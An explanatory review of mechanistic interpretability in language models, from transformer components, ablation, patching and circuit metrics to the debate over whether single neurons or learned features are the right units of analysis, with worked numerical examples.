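# Interpreting neural networks as systems of interacting parts, and the limits of studying single neurons

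## Neurons, networks and levels of explanation

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through a very large number of simple arithmetic units, called neurons. Engineers choose how the neurons are arranged, but they don't write rules for the network's behaviour. Instead, a training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections between neurons, called weights, until the outputs are right, or nearly right, on a huge set of examples. Anyone with a copy of the trained network can look up every weight and every intermediate number, but it is much harder to work out what those numbers mean. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to do this, and they disagree about whether to study single neurons, learned combinations of neurons, patterns across thousands of neurons, or the system as a whole.

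Neuroscientists had a version of this argument first. David Marr proposed in 1982 that a full account of an information-processing system needs three levels: the problem it solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical machinery that runs the procedure. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, apply this scheme to language models. The machinery is ordinary computer hardware, and the code specifies both the training objective and the matrix multiplications that turn input text into output text. Yet nobody can predict from these what a trained model will be able to do. Researchers still lack a description that people can follow of the procedure the trained weights carry out.

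### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words; a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". It looks up a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of blocks. It converts the final vector into a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

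The running vector at each token position is the residual stream. Every block contains an attention layer and an MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron), and both add their output to the stream. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, the stream after block i is

rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ + mᵢ

where aᵢ is the output of the attention layer and mᵢ that of the MLP layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and all the layers exchange information through it.

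An attention layer consists of several attention heads that work in parallel, each moving information from one token position to another. For example, the vector for "bat" may at first represent both the animal and the sports equipment, then only the equipment once attention has brought in information from the word "baseball" earlier in the text.

The MLP layer works on each position separately, and this is where the neurons are. A plain neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a nonlinearity:

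h = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the numbers in the residual stream (after a rescaling step), the w's are the neuron's input weights, b is a constant, and h is the neuron's activation. A common choice for f is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With inputs 2 and 1, weights 1 and −1, and b = 0.5, the sum is 1.5 and the activation is also 1.5. With the inputs swapped, the sum is −0.5 and the activation is 0. The neuron then multiplies its activation by a vector of output weights and adds the result to the residual stream. Without f, the layer would be equivalent to one matrix multiplication, however many neurons it had.

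Most recent models use a slightly more complicated unit. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, examined twelve models from the Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen, Yi and Gemma families, and all of them have gated neurons, which compute two weighted sums of the same input and multiply them. In the SwiGLU version (leaving out constants),

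h = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

where Swish is a smooth relative of ReLU that dips slightly below zero for negative inputs. The activation can now be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, and a negative activation subtracts the output vector from the stream. Each of the two sums can have either sign, so there are four combinations, and Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, a tool for inspecting such neurons, report that the four sometimes have quite different functions. Looking only at the texts that produce the highest activations, the traditional way to study a neuron, covers part of this range at best.

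Elhage and colleagues note that a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model the stream carries the output of 100 times as many neurons as it has dimensions. The stream's coordinates are arbitrary, since the model would behave exactly the same if the stream were rotated together with every matrix that touches it. Rotating the neurons would change the result, because the nonlinearity acts on each of them separately. Arora and colleagues call the neurons a privileged basis for this reason. Single neurons therefore have a better claim to be natural units than single coordinates of the stream, though the claim still needs evidence.

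### Emergence

The classic argument against expecting too much from the parts comes from physics. In *More Is Different*, Anderson (1972) accepted that all matter obeys the same fundamental laws but denied that anyone could reconstruct the world from them. He argued that new properties appear at each level of complexity, and that understanding them takes research as fundamental as any other. His best example is superconductivity, the flow of electric current without resistance, which physicists explained only some 30 years after they had all the basic laws they needed. Anderson thought synthesis from the parts was all but impossible, but he expected analysis to be fruitful and gave the reduction of genetics to biochemistry as an example.

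Emergence, in the modest sense that matters for interpreting networks, is organisation in the whole system that nobody can find by examining its parts one at a time. The parts and their connections together still determine what the whole does. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, define it more strictly, requiring a new, shorter description of the system that still predicts its behaviour without the microscopic detail. Emergence in this sense need not be abrupt. In their standard example, fluid dynamics, a molecular description must track the position and momentum of every particle, whereas the fluid equations need only bulk quantities such as mass and pressure.

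In the literature on language models, "emergent" usually means something else. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Krakauer and colleagues cite three-digit addition: a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

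Researchers disagree about how sudden such jumps are. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that the choice of metric can create the jump, because a score that counts only exactly correct answers can rise abruptly while smoother measures of the same models improve steadily. For example, suppose that an answer has three digits and that the model gets each digit right independently. Per-digit accuracies of about 22%, 43% and 93% would then produce the scores of 1%, 8% and 80%, and those accuracies rise at a fairly even pace with each doubling of model size. The per-digit figures are calculated from the scores, not measured. Other researchers doubt that all abilities improve this smoothly.

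This dispute can stay open here, because a benchmark curve does not show whether a network has reorganised internally. Krakauer and colleagues note that a half-written program may fail every test until its last loop is in place and then pass them all, with no emergence in their sense. Internal reorganisation also seems possible without any increase in scale. Their example is a small transformer that other researchers trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello. It appeared to form an internal model of the board, though Krakauer and colleagues call the evidence incomplete. In a trained system, where training has adjusted every component individually, they think only examining the internals can settle whether emergence has occurred.

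### What two neurons can hide

A toy case shows how a study of single units can miss organisation. Let a and b be two quantities that matter to a network, and let two neurons have the activations

h1 = a + b
h2 = a − b

Suppose two neurons have activations h1 = a + b and h2 = a − b. Neither activation alone determines a. For example, h1 is 3 both when a = 1 and b = 2 and when a = 2 and b = 1, so someone who recorded only the first neuron could not tell these cases apart. But (h1 + h2)/2 always equals a, and (h1 − h2)/2 always equals b, so a later layer can recover either quantity exactly with one weighted sum.

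If a and b vary independently and by similar amounts, each neuron's correlation with a and with b is about 0.71 in absolute size. A researcher studying the neurons one by one would conclude that each is loosely related to both quantities. Switching a neuron off would not resolve this. With h1 set to zero, the later layer that uses a receives (a − b)/2 instead, so its error depends on b. There are enough neurons to carry both quantities, but each quantity lies along a direction at 45 degrees to the neurons. (The example needs activations that can go negative, as those of gated neurons can; ReLU would cut off the negative values of h2.) How often trained networks arrange things like this is an empirical question that the toy case cannot answer.

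To an observer, h1 would look like a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several things that seem unrelated. The best-known example, from an early image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, observe that whether a neuron counts as polysemantic can depend on what one treats as a single concept, and that responses that seem unrelated at first may turn out to share a regularity once someone understands the computation they serve.

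### Switching parts off and swapping them

Observing when a neuron fires does not show whether the network uses that activity, so researchers intervene. The simplest intervention is ablation, which compares the model's score on a task before and after fixing the chosen unit's activation at zero or at its average over a dataset. The later layers compute as usual. The average is a somewhat better choice, since zero has no special meaning for most units. However, either value can push the network into states that never occur in normal use, and the drop in performance then shows little about what the unit normally does.

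Ablation is also blunt. To complete "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", a model must handle the fact that the sentence is English, that it concerns a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Removing a unit hurts performance if the unit matters to any of these. Activation patching isolates one of them by copying an activation from a second run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the procedure:

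1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in".
2. Choose the activations to test, for instance the output of one MLP layer.
3. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save those activations.
4. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite the chosen activations with the saved ones.
5. See how far the logits have moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
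6. Repeat for every layer or unit of interest.

If the answer moves towards Paris, the patched activations carry information about which landmark the prompt names. This test will not detect parts that respond the same way to both prompts, such as any that register that the question is about location.

Copying activations between runs can give different results depending on the direction. The clean prompt produces the behaviour, and the corrupted prompt is an altered version of it. Copying corrupted activations into the clean run (noising) tests whether a part is necessary for the behaviour. Copying clean activations into the corrupted run (denoising) tests whether the part is sufficient to restore it. If an output requires both A and B, noising either one breaks the behaviour, so noising finds both, but denoising A alone does nothing because B is still corrupted. If either A or B is enough,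 denoising finds both, but noising A alone does nothing because B still produces the output. Heimersheim and Nanda say that both arrangements can occur in real transformers, the second, for example, when one attention head backs up another. Testing parts one at a time in only one direction can therefore miss parts that matter.

### Scoring a circuit

Once such tests have turned up a set of parts that seem to produce a behaviour, researchers call the set, with its connections, a circuit, and they need to know how much of the behaviour it accounts for. Arora and colleagues use two standard measures. Both start from a score for the behaviour. In a test of grammar, for instance, the score might be the logit for "are" minus the logit for "is" after the words "The parents". One takes this score four times: for the full model, with everything ablated, with only the circuit left running, and with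 only the circuit removed. Then

faithfulness = (circuit alone − everything ablated) / (full model − everything ablated)

completeness = (circuit removed − everything ablated) / (full model − everything ablated)

If the full model scores 4, the fully ablated model 0, the circuit alone 3.6, and the model without the circuit 0.2, then faithfulness is 3.6/4 = 0.9 and completeness is 0.2/4 = 0.05. A perfect circuit would have a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. The name "completeness" is confusing because a lower number means a more complete circuit, since less of the behaviour remains when the circuit is removed.

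A circuit can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If the model without the circuit still scored 3 in the example above, completeness would be 0.75 while faithfulness stayed at 0.9, which would suggest that the network has another way to reach the same answer. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) found such cases among circuits of up to 50 neurons, extracted for 16 prompts in the style of children's stories. It measured completeness more simply, as the share of the target word's probability that remains when the circuit is ablated. At 20 neurons, 14 of the 16 circuits had a faithfulness of at least 0.95, but ablation reduced the remaining share to 0.2 or less for only 11. Faithfulness can exceed 1 when the neurons outside the circuit, on balance, lower the model's score for the answer.

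The scores also depend on the kind of intervention used. In early experiments for *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), activation patching gave good scores more easily than mean ablation, but the resulting circuits were unsatisfying on inspection. The paper's final circuits, based on mean ablation, still fall short of the stricter standard of causal scrubbing, which swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the proposed explanation implies that this should make no difference. A faithfulness score of 0.9 therefore applies only to the behaviour, prompts and intervention tested.

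### Four views

Researchers who share these tools still part ways over what to apply them to.

- **Single neurons.** Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), argues that most neurons in modern models have a job one can describe, so that researchers can study a network in its own units.
- **Features and circuits.** On this view the right units are features, usually directions in activation space that a second network has to learn to pick out, together with the circuits that connect them.
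- **Populations.** Here meaning lies in the joint activity of many neurons, in shapes such as the loops that the days of the week and the months of the year form in activation space, which Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* describes.
- **The whole system.** Supporters of this approach begin with the behaviour and large-scale organisation of the network, and turn to its parts once they have a higher-level description for the parts to explain.

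## The view that single neurons are readable after all

Researchers trying to interpret deep networks started with single neurons, and at first this went fairly well. Tigges and colleagues point to studies from 2012 to 2021 in which single neurons closely matched recognisable concepts. But other neurons seemed to match no particular concept, and much of the field moved on to learned features. Some of the researchers who now want to return to neurons helped produce the evidence against using them.

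### Why researchers gave up on neurons

The neuron that responded to both cat faces and car fronts comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier used in much of the field's early work. Nobody had a concept that covered both, so the neuron appeared to detect two unrelated things. The model's last layer seemed even harder to interpret. Cammarata, who studied it at the time, recalls that almost none of its neurons had an easily recognizable meaning.

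In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit that seemed to explain why single neurons respond to unrelated things. A car feature appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons. They concluded that the network had stored the car signal in these neurons, where later neurons could recover it by adding up the right combination, much as a later layer can recover a from h1 and h2 in the toy case of two neurons. This circuit became the original illustration of superposition. If networks store features this way because they have too few neurons, the set of features that excites a given neuron is close to arbitrary, since many other assignments would have worked almost as well. Researchers would then have to separate the mixtures before studying anything, usually by training a second network such as a sparse autoencoder.

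Scores for language models pointed the same way. In 2023 Anthropic researchers rated the neurons of a small one-layer model on a rubric with a maximum of 14. The median neuron got 0, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. That year an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even on its most generous measure. Both figures depend on the describer as well as the network, since a neuron scores badly if it has no describable job or if the person or program describing it misses the job it has.

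### The same evidence, read again

Cammarata now thinks that he and others misread the vision evidence. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an October article in MIT Technology Review, he contends that the cat-and-car neuron responded to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. If he is right, the neuron responds to a single feature that the researchers had no word for, not to two unrelated things as they had thought. Testing the neuron with V shapes that belong to neither cats nor cars would help to separate the two readings, because these shapes should excite it if the new reading is right and have little effect if the old one is.

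Cammarata objects to the dog-neuron example because, he says, no later neuron collects the car signal hidden among the dog neurons, and hiding it is useful only if one does. He now regards the circuit as ordinary generalisation and composition. It was the only example of its kind that he and Olah showed, and he knows of no other published one. His objection is a serious problem for the example. The lack of a second example matters less, because it depends on how hard people have looked.

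Cammarata found better evidence by retraining InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, but with later architectural improvements that engineers had introduced to help deep layers learn. In this version, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons are easy to interpret. Since the number of neurons was the same, a shortage of them cannot by itself have made the original neurons hard to interpret. He blames flaws in the old architecture that made the later layers overflow, and weak tools that made those layers look more incoherent than they were.

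Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks combine unrelated concepts in one neuron because they lack room, the smallest versions should be the least readable. He reports that they remain broadly readable and that their neurons cover coarser concepts. A small network may have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a large one has separate neurons for specific cars. This is probably the essay's strongest argument against superposition in vision models. However, it concerns only image classifiers, and an easily interpreted neuron can also carry some information that appears only in combination with other neurons.

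Cammarata proposes that the neurons that still seem to do several things develop through a process he calls recursive generalization. In this process, a neuron begins to respond to things related to what it already detects, then to things related to those. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might well call its triggers unrelated. Cammarata also retrained the original InceptionV1 design and followed the least legible neurons he could find, and found that they too were extending to things related to what they already detected.

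A researcher who already knows both triggers can usually think of a link between them, because a long enough chain of associations can connect almost anything, so finding a link is weak support for the account. Saved copies of the model from training allow a partial check. If the account is right, each new trigger should appear next to one that the neuron already had, as "diy" did after "iy". Arbitrary packing gives no reason to expect such an order. Cammarata says that the pattern holds everywhere he has looked, which is encouraging but weaker evidence than a count over a random sample of neurons.

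### Poles and the 90% figure

Cammarata's main estimate for language models concerns the poles of neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) defines a pole as one sign of a neuron's activation, so each neuron has a positive and a negative pole. The distinction matters because current models use a gated design. Suppose a neuron's gate sum is 2, which Swish turns into about 1.76. If its second sum is 3, the activation is about 5.3 and the neuron adds 5.3 times its output vector to the residual stream. If the second sum is −3, the activation is about −5.3 and the neuron subtracts the same amount. The two cases have opposite effects on the model and can arise on quite different texts.

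In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, often along with minor related ones. About 7% had two related jobs, and about 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

This is far from 1.7%, but the two numbers don't measure the same thing, because the models are different, the tools are better, and the unit is now half a neuron. A neuron with one job at each pole counts as two clean poles, although a researcher in 2023 might have called it polysemantic. If a neuron's two poles were clean independently of each other, a 90% rate for poles would mean that both poles were clean in about 81% of neurons (0.9 × 0.9), and many of those neurons would still have two jobs. This is only an illustration, since clean poles may well cluster in the same neurons.

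The figure also depends on how weak an activation can be and still count. Cammarata gives the example of a neuron for the Titanic that responds more weakly to other voyages and to the steam engines of the period. A neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with Trump. Whether such a neuron has one job or several depends on how broadly a job is defined. In the smaller samples that he examined more closely, counting only strong activations, about 97% of cases were not arbitrary mixtures. He puts little weight on any single score and says he kept one in the essay because early reviewers felt lost without it.

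Some neurons appeared to have a second function only because of how the tool analyzed them. The Titanic neuron seemed to have unrelated functions until Cammarata noticed that it was often detecting that the word "boat" came next. The tool had missed this because it considered only the text before each activation.

### Testing the neurons of one model

The essay presents its view as a working hypothesis. Tigges and colleagues, a Goodfire group that includes Cammarata, followed it in November with measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They name three results that would have shown that neurons are the wrong unit of analysis. First, individual neurons might rarely play an identifiable role, while clusters or directions do. Second, a neuron might take extreme values on inputs too varied to describe briefly. Third, the descriptions might be too vague to predict when and how strongly the neuron fires.

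Tigges and colleagues began by removing weak activations. The model is a mixture of experts, so each MLP layer contains many smaller MLPs, the experts, and a routing step selects a few of them for each token. The researchers kept the strongest activations in the selected experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. That leaves 320 of 4,096 neurons per layer, as inneratom-ai notes, plus a shared expert that runs on every token, which they did not change. The language-modelling loss, which measures prediction error, rose by 2.9%.

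For example, a loss of 2, in units of the natural logarithm, would rise to 2.058, and the typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token would fall from 13.5% to 12.8%. So on any given token, the model can predict almost as well with a small part of its activity. Tigges and colleagues find that a neuron exerts most of its influence when its activation is in the top 3% or the bottom 3% of its values. This considerably strengthens the case that single neurons are readable, because weak activations are the hardest to describe.

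The 8% of neurons are chosen separately for each token, so a neuron left out for one token may be essential for the next. The loss is also an average over ordinary text, so the model could get much worse at a rare skill without the loss changing much. A strong activation could still represent an arbitrary mixture of things, which is why the other tests matter. It is also unclear whether larger models are easier to study this way, because in inneratom-ai's comparison of 23 models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons per token but a greater number of them.

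The next test asked how many different things a neuron does. Grouping the texts that excite it would have been the traditional approach, but Tigges and colleagues grouped the computations instead:

1. They traced which earlier neurons drove the neuron's activation and which later neurons used its output. These connections form a subcircuit.
2. They identified the function that the neuron served in each subcircuit.
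3. They clustered the subcircuits into groups, which they call modes.

Most neurons had either a single mode or one whose causal effect far outweighed that of the others. The rest had only a few important modes. A neuron for Colorado, for example, also had a rare "Tornado" mode. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic. They claim that a neuron's important activations serve a small set of functions, which is weaker than claiming that every neuron has one meaning.

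Clustering can produce tidy groups even from data with little structure, so a small number of modes is weak evidence on its own. Tigges and colleagues therefore also tested random directions as baselines. A random direction mixes many neurons with random weights, and nothing in the network's design singles it out. If random directions came out as tidy as neurons, the tidiness would reflect the method or the text, and there would be no reason to prefer neurons over any other way of dividing the layer. The argument that neurons are the network's natural units requires them to be clearly tidier than random directions.

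### What a good description can do

Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents run experiments on neurons and describe each one in ordinary language. They checked the descriptions by measuring what a separate judge model could do with them.

In the detection test, the judge had to say whether a neuron would fire on a passage, and it was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This rules out descriptions that are empty or plainly wrong, but random text is easy to tell apart. The description "text about Colorado" would separate passages on Colorado from most other writing even if the neuron also fired on every mention of Wyoming. Passages that nearly fit the description would make a harder test.

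The accuracy can also mislead when the neuron rarely fires. Suppose the neuron fires on one passage in a thousand, and the judge is right 95% of the time both on passages where the neuron fires and on those where it doesn't. Among 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly pick out 95 and wrongly flag about 5,000, so fewer than 2% of its positive answers would be right. A description can therefore pass the detection test and still be a poor guide to where the neuron fires in a large body of text.

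The simulation test is more demanding because it asks how strongly the neuron fires at each token. The researchers switched the neuron off, which damaged the model's predictions, and then measured how much of the damage the judge's simulated activations could undo. In simplified form, the score is

recovery = (loss with the neuron off − loss with simulated activations) / (loss with the neuron off − best achievable loss)

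Suppose the loss is 2.10 with the neuron off and the best achievable loss is 2.02. A simulation that lowers the loss to about 2.04 then recovers 73% of the restorable damage, the figure that Tigges and colleagues report. This is much better evidence than detection, since the description has to capture what the rest of the model uses from the neuron. But the test covers strong activations, and the percentage leaves out any damage that cannot be restored. The test also covers neurons one at a time, so its score does not measure how much error might build up from layer to layer if someone replaced thousands of neurons with simulations at once.

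Finally, the judge used the descriptions to write new text, which made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This tested the descriptions on unseen input, and a description that merely summarised the examples the agent had seen would probably fail. The result shows that the descriptions identify something that strongly activates the neurons, though other things might activate them too.

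### Reading a neuron by its output

Much of the older evidence concerned what makes a neuron fire, but Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, look at what a neuron contributes when it fires. A neuron can only add or subtract multiples of one fixed vector, so they treat it as a vector that the context switches on.

One of their examples, a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, is active on a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The questions have almost nothing else in common, but on both the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John". An automated description of when the neuron fires didn't mention John. The neuron promotes "John" at its negative pole, by subtracting its output vector.

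Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved outputs from one layer to another and found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts were more spread out, so making the model get one wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

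This greatly weakens the old examples, though some of the difficulty remains on the input side. The John neuron has one clear effect, but it would be a poor detector of questions about hacking because it would also respond to questions about the Bible. The companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), finds that neurons steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do. Neurons generally detect harmful text better than keyword search does, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples.

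### Finding the neurons behind a behaviour

A neuron that makes sense on its own may still be a poor unit for circuits if every behaviour needs a large share of the model's neurons. Before Cammarata's essay appeared, Arora and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce and at Stanford, tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The model must choose "are" after "The parents" and "is" after "The parent". Harder versions, such as "The secretaries near the cars", put another noun between the subject and the verb.

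Patching every neuron separately would take far too long, so researchers estimate each one's importance from gradients. A gradient says how fast the score would change if one nudged the activation slightly. For a neuron v, the basic estimate is

importance of v = (v on the original prompt − v on the altered prompt) × gradient of the score with respect to v

The altered prompt switches the subject between singular and plural, and the score is the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one. A gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, but the difference between the prompts may be large, and the network's nonlinearities can make the gradient change a lot between them. The usual remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient at several points between the two activations, but it is slow, and it is noisy in deep models.

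Arora and colleagues use a method called RelP. It runs the model normally, but when it computes gradients it treats every nonlinear step as a linear one that happens to give the right answer on this prompt:

- In the rescaling step before each layer, it holds the scaling factor fixed.
- In attention, it holds fixed how much each position attends to every other.
- In Swish, which multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1, it holds that number fixed.
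- Where the model multiplies two quantities, as in a gated neuron, it halves the gradient through each.

The gated neuron from earlier has a gate sum of 2, a second sum of 3 and an activation of 5.3. With zero as the baseline, ordinary gradients give the gate sum a credit of 6.5 and the second sum a credit of 5.3. The total is 11.8, more than twice the activation they are supposed to account for. RelP gives each sum about 2.6, and the two credits add up to 5.3. Because the total credit stays the same on the way back through the network, one can trace the final score to the neurons that produced it. This takes a single backward pass, whereas Integrated Gradients used ten in the comparison.

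Arora and colleagues use RelP only to choose the neurons. They rank neurons on 300 pairs of prompts, then run the original model on 40 new pairs with all but the top-ranked neurons fixed at their average activations. An error in RelP could make them overlook a good circuit but couldn't make a bad one pass this test. With about 200 neurons, faithfulness and completeness were both close to perfect. Circuits of sparse autoencoder features needed to be about the same size.

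Earlier work found neurons much worse than learned features, partly because many studies used MLP outputs, which a layer adds to the residual stream after its output weights have mixed the neurons together. Arora and colleagues used the activations before this mixing and got circuits about 100 times smaller, even with the older Integrated Gradients method. They attribute this to the neurons being a privileged basis, which the output coordinates are not. RelP then closed most of the remaining gap to the learned features. Arora and colleagues also suggest that gated neurons and mixtures of experts may favour sparse activity, which would fit Cammarata's view that newer designs have made networks easier to read.

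The result concerns the circuit's size, and a small circuit may still be hard to understand. The test also fixed only neurons, so attention worked as usual. Starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, Arora and colleagues had to keep about 100,000 connections to get above 80% faithfulness. A person could read 200 neuron descriptions in an afternoon, but not 100,000 connections.

### From Dallas to Austin

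Arora and colleagues looked for steps of reasoning in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They asked the model questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model could answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, or it could use a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. Another group had already used learned features to find the intermediate step in a different model.

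For the Dallas question, RelP picked out 257 neurons. The researchers read automatically generated descriptions of them and selected 23 that seemed especially meaningful. These fell into the same six groups that had appeared in the earlier work: capital, state, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin".

They then multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4 and looked at the model's answer. For five of the six groups, this changed the top answer in a way that matched the group's supposed role. Changing the "state" group didn't affect the top answer. The most telling result came from suppressing the Texas group, which made the model name the capital of another state. This would be hard to explain if the model had simply memorised "Dallas, Austin".

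The description of one neuron in layer 23 referred to the word "is" in sentences about state capitals. Scaling this neuron's activation alone could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, for instance from Austin to Texas, on most of the 50 questions.

The experiment gives good evidence for an intermediate step without a second network, but it is far from a complete explanation. The 23 neurons make up 9% of the circuit, and the researchers chose them because their descriptions made sense. The group names are also only approximate. One of the two Dallas neurons responds primarily to Houston, and a "say Austin" neuron is about words ending in "un". Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They want better ways to group neurons and describe the groups.

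### Potts's objection and the limits of the claim

According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University told MIT Technology Review that Cammarata's essay was barely more than a hunch and left the underlying problems as hard as before. Potts knows neuron-level work well, and Arora and colleagues thank him for comments on their draft.

The first half of the objection was fair when Potts made it. The essay is presented as a hypothesis, and Cammarata said that technical results would follow. The November measurements partly address the objection with numbers that others can check, and work by Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic gives some support from outside Goodfire.

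The second half is harder to answer. A list of what each neuron does would be a big step forward, but someone would still have to explain how thousands of them produce one answer, and the Dallas circuit shows how much work that can take even for a short question. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also found the essay interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers still understand only a tiny fraction of leading models.

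Another concern is the text researchers use to test their neurons. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises the Goodfire work but recalls that people originally wanted to reverse-engineer language models to explain, and perhaps anticipate, harmful behaviour that nobody expected. Such behaviour may appear on unusual prompts, where a neuron description that works well on ordinary text could fail. An average loss over ordinary text would not reveal that failure.

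Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the answer, because it sells interpretability tools. Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, an interview with the company's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, mentions a research agent at $1,000 a month. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work. This is a good reason for other groups to repeat the measurements on other models, though it doesn't make the measurements wrong.

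Cammarata has said that some readers took his claims too far. He told MIT Technology Review that the news is not a full solution and that researchers still don't know how much combinations of neurons matter. Balsam's position is also narrower than the essay's title. He considers MLP layers already fairly sparse and tractable, but he expects researchers will need other tools for attention and for the residual stream, where there are no neurons.

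## The view that learned features and circuits are the right units

The case for learned features starts from a shortage of space in the residual stream. The stream has no neurons of its own, and every layer adds its results to it. If those results include more distinct features than the stream has dimensions, some features have to share space, and a researcher who wants to know what the stream contains must find a way to separate them. This is true even if the neurons in the MLP layers are easy to interpret.

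### Three features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that a small network can learn to store more features than it has dimensions. Their network compresses a list of features x into a shorter vector h and then tries to recover the list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature. Multiplying h by Wᵀ measures how far h points along each direction. b is a list of constants, and training adjusts W and b to bring x′ as close to x as possible.

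Suppose there are three features and two dimensions. Three directions in a plane can't all be at right angles to one another. If the features are equally important and equally rare, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with the directions 120 degrees apart. For directions of length 1, the overlap between any two is cos 120°, or −0.5.

Let b be zero. If only the first feature is active, with a value of 1, the three readouts are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU turns the negative numbers into zeros, so the network recovers 1, 0, 0. If the first two features are both active with a value of 1, each readout gets 1 from its own feature and −0.5 from the other, for a total of 0.5. The third readout is −1, which ReLU turns into zero. The output has the right two features active, but at half their true values. If all three features are active with a value of 1, their directions cancel and every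 readout is 0.

The scheme therefore pays only if features rarely occur together. Suppose each feature is active with probability p, independently of the others, and always has the value 1 when it is active. A network that gives two features a dimension each and drops the third makes a squared error of 1 whenever the third is active, or p on average. The triangle makes no error with one active feature, an error of 0.5 with two, and an error of 3 with all three. On average that comes to

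3p²(1 − p) × 0.5 + p³ × 3 = 1.5p² + 1.5p³

At p = 0.5, the triangle's error is slightly larger, at 0.56 compared with 0.5. At p = 0.1 its error is about six times smaller, and at p = 0.01 about 66 times smaller. Many features of text are at least this rare, since few sentences mention Dallas or contain computer code.

A network's ability to represent more features than it has dimensions depends as much on the ReLU as on the features being rare. Elhage and colleagues explain that a purely linear network never performs better by representing the extra features, so it keeps the most important ones and drops the rest. With a ReLU, negative overlap causes no error when only one feature is active, and a slightly negative bias b can remove small positive overlaps too. As the researchers made the features rarer, their networks represented more of them, arranged in opposite pairs, triangles, pentagons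 and tetrahedra. Some networks could compute the absolute value of features stored this way. These results led the researchers to suggest that real networks noisily simulate much larger ones, in which every feature would have its own neuron.

They also warned that it was very unclear how much would carry over to real networks. They had designed their data so that its features were rare and separate, whereas Cammarata objects that real networks mostly group related things. The toy model shows that arbitrary packing is possible and sometimes optimal, but only evidence from trained models can show how common it is.

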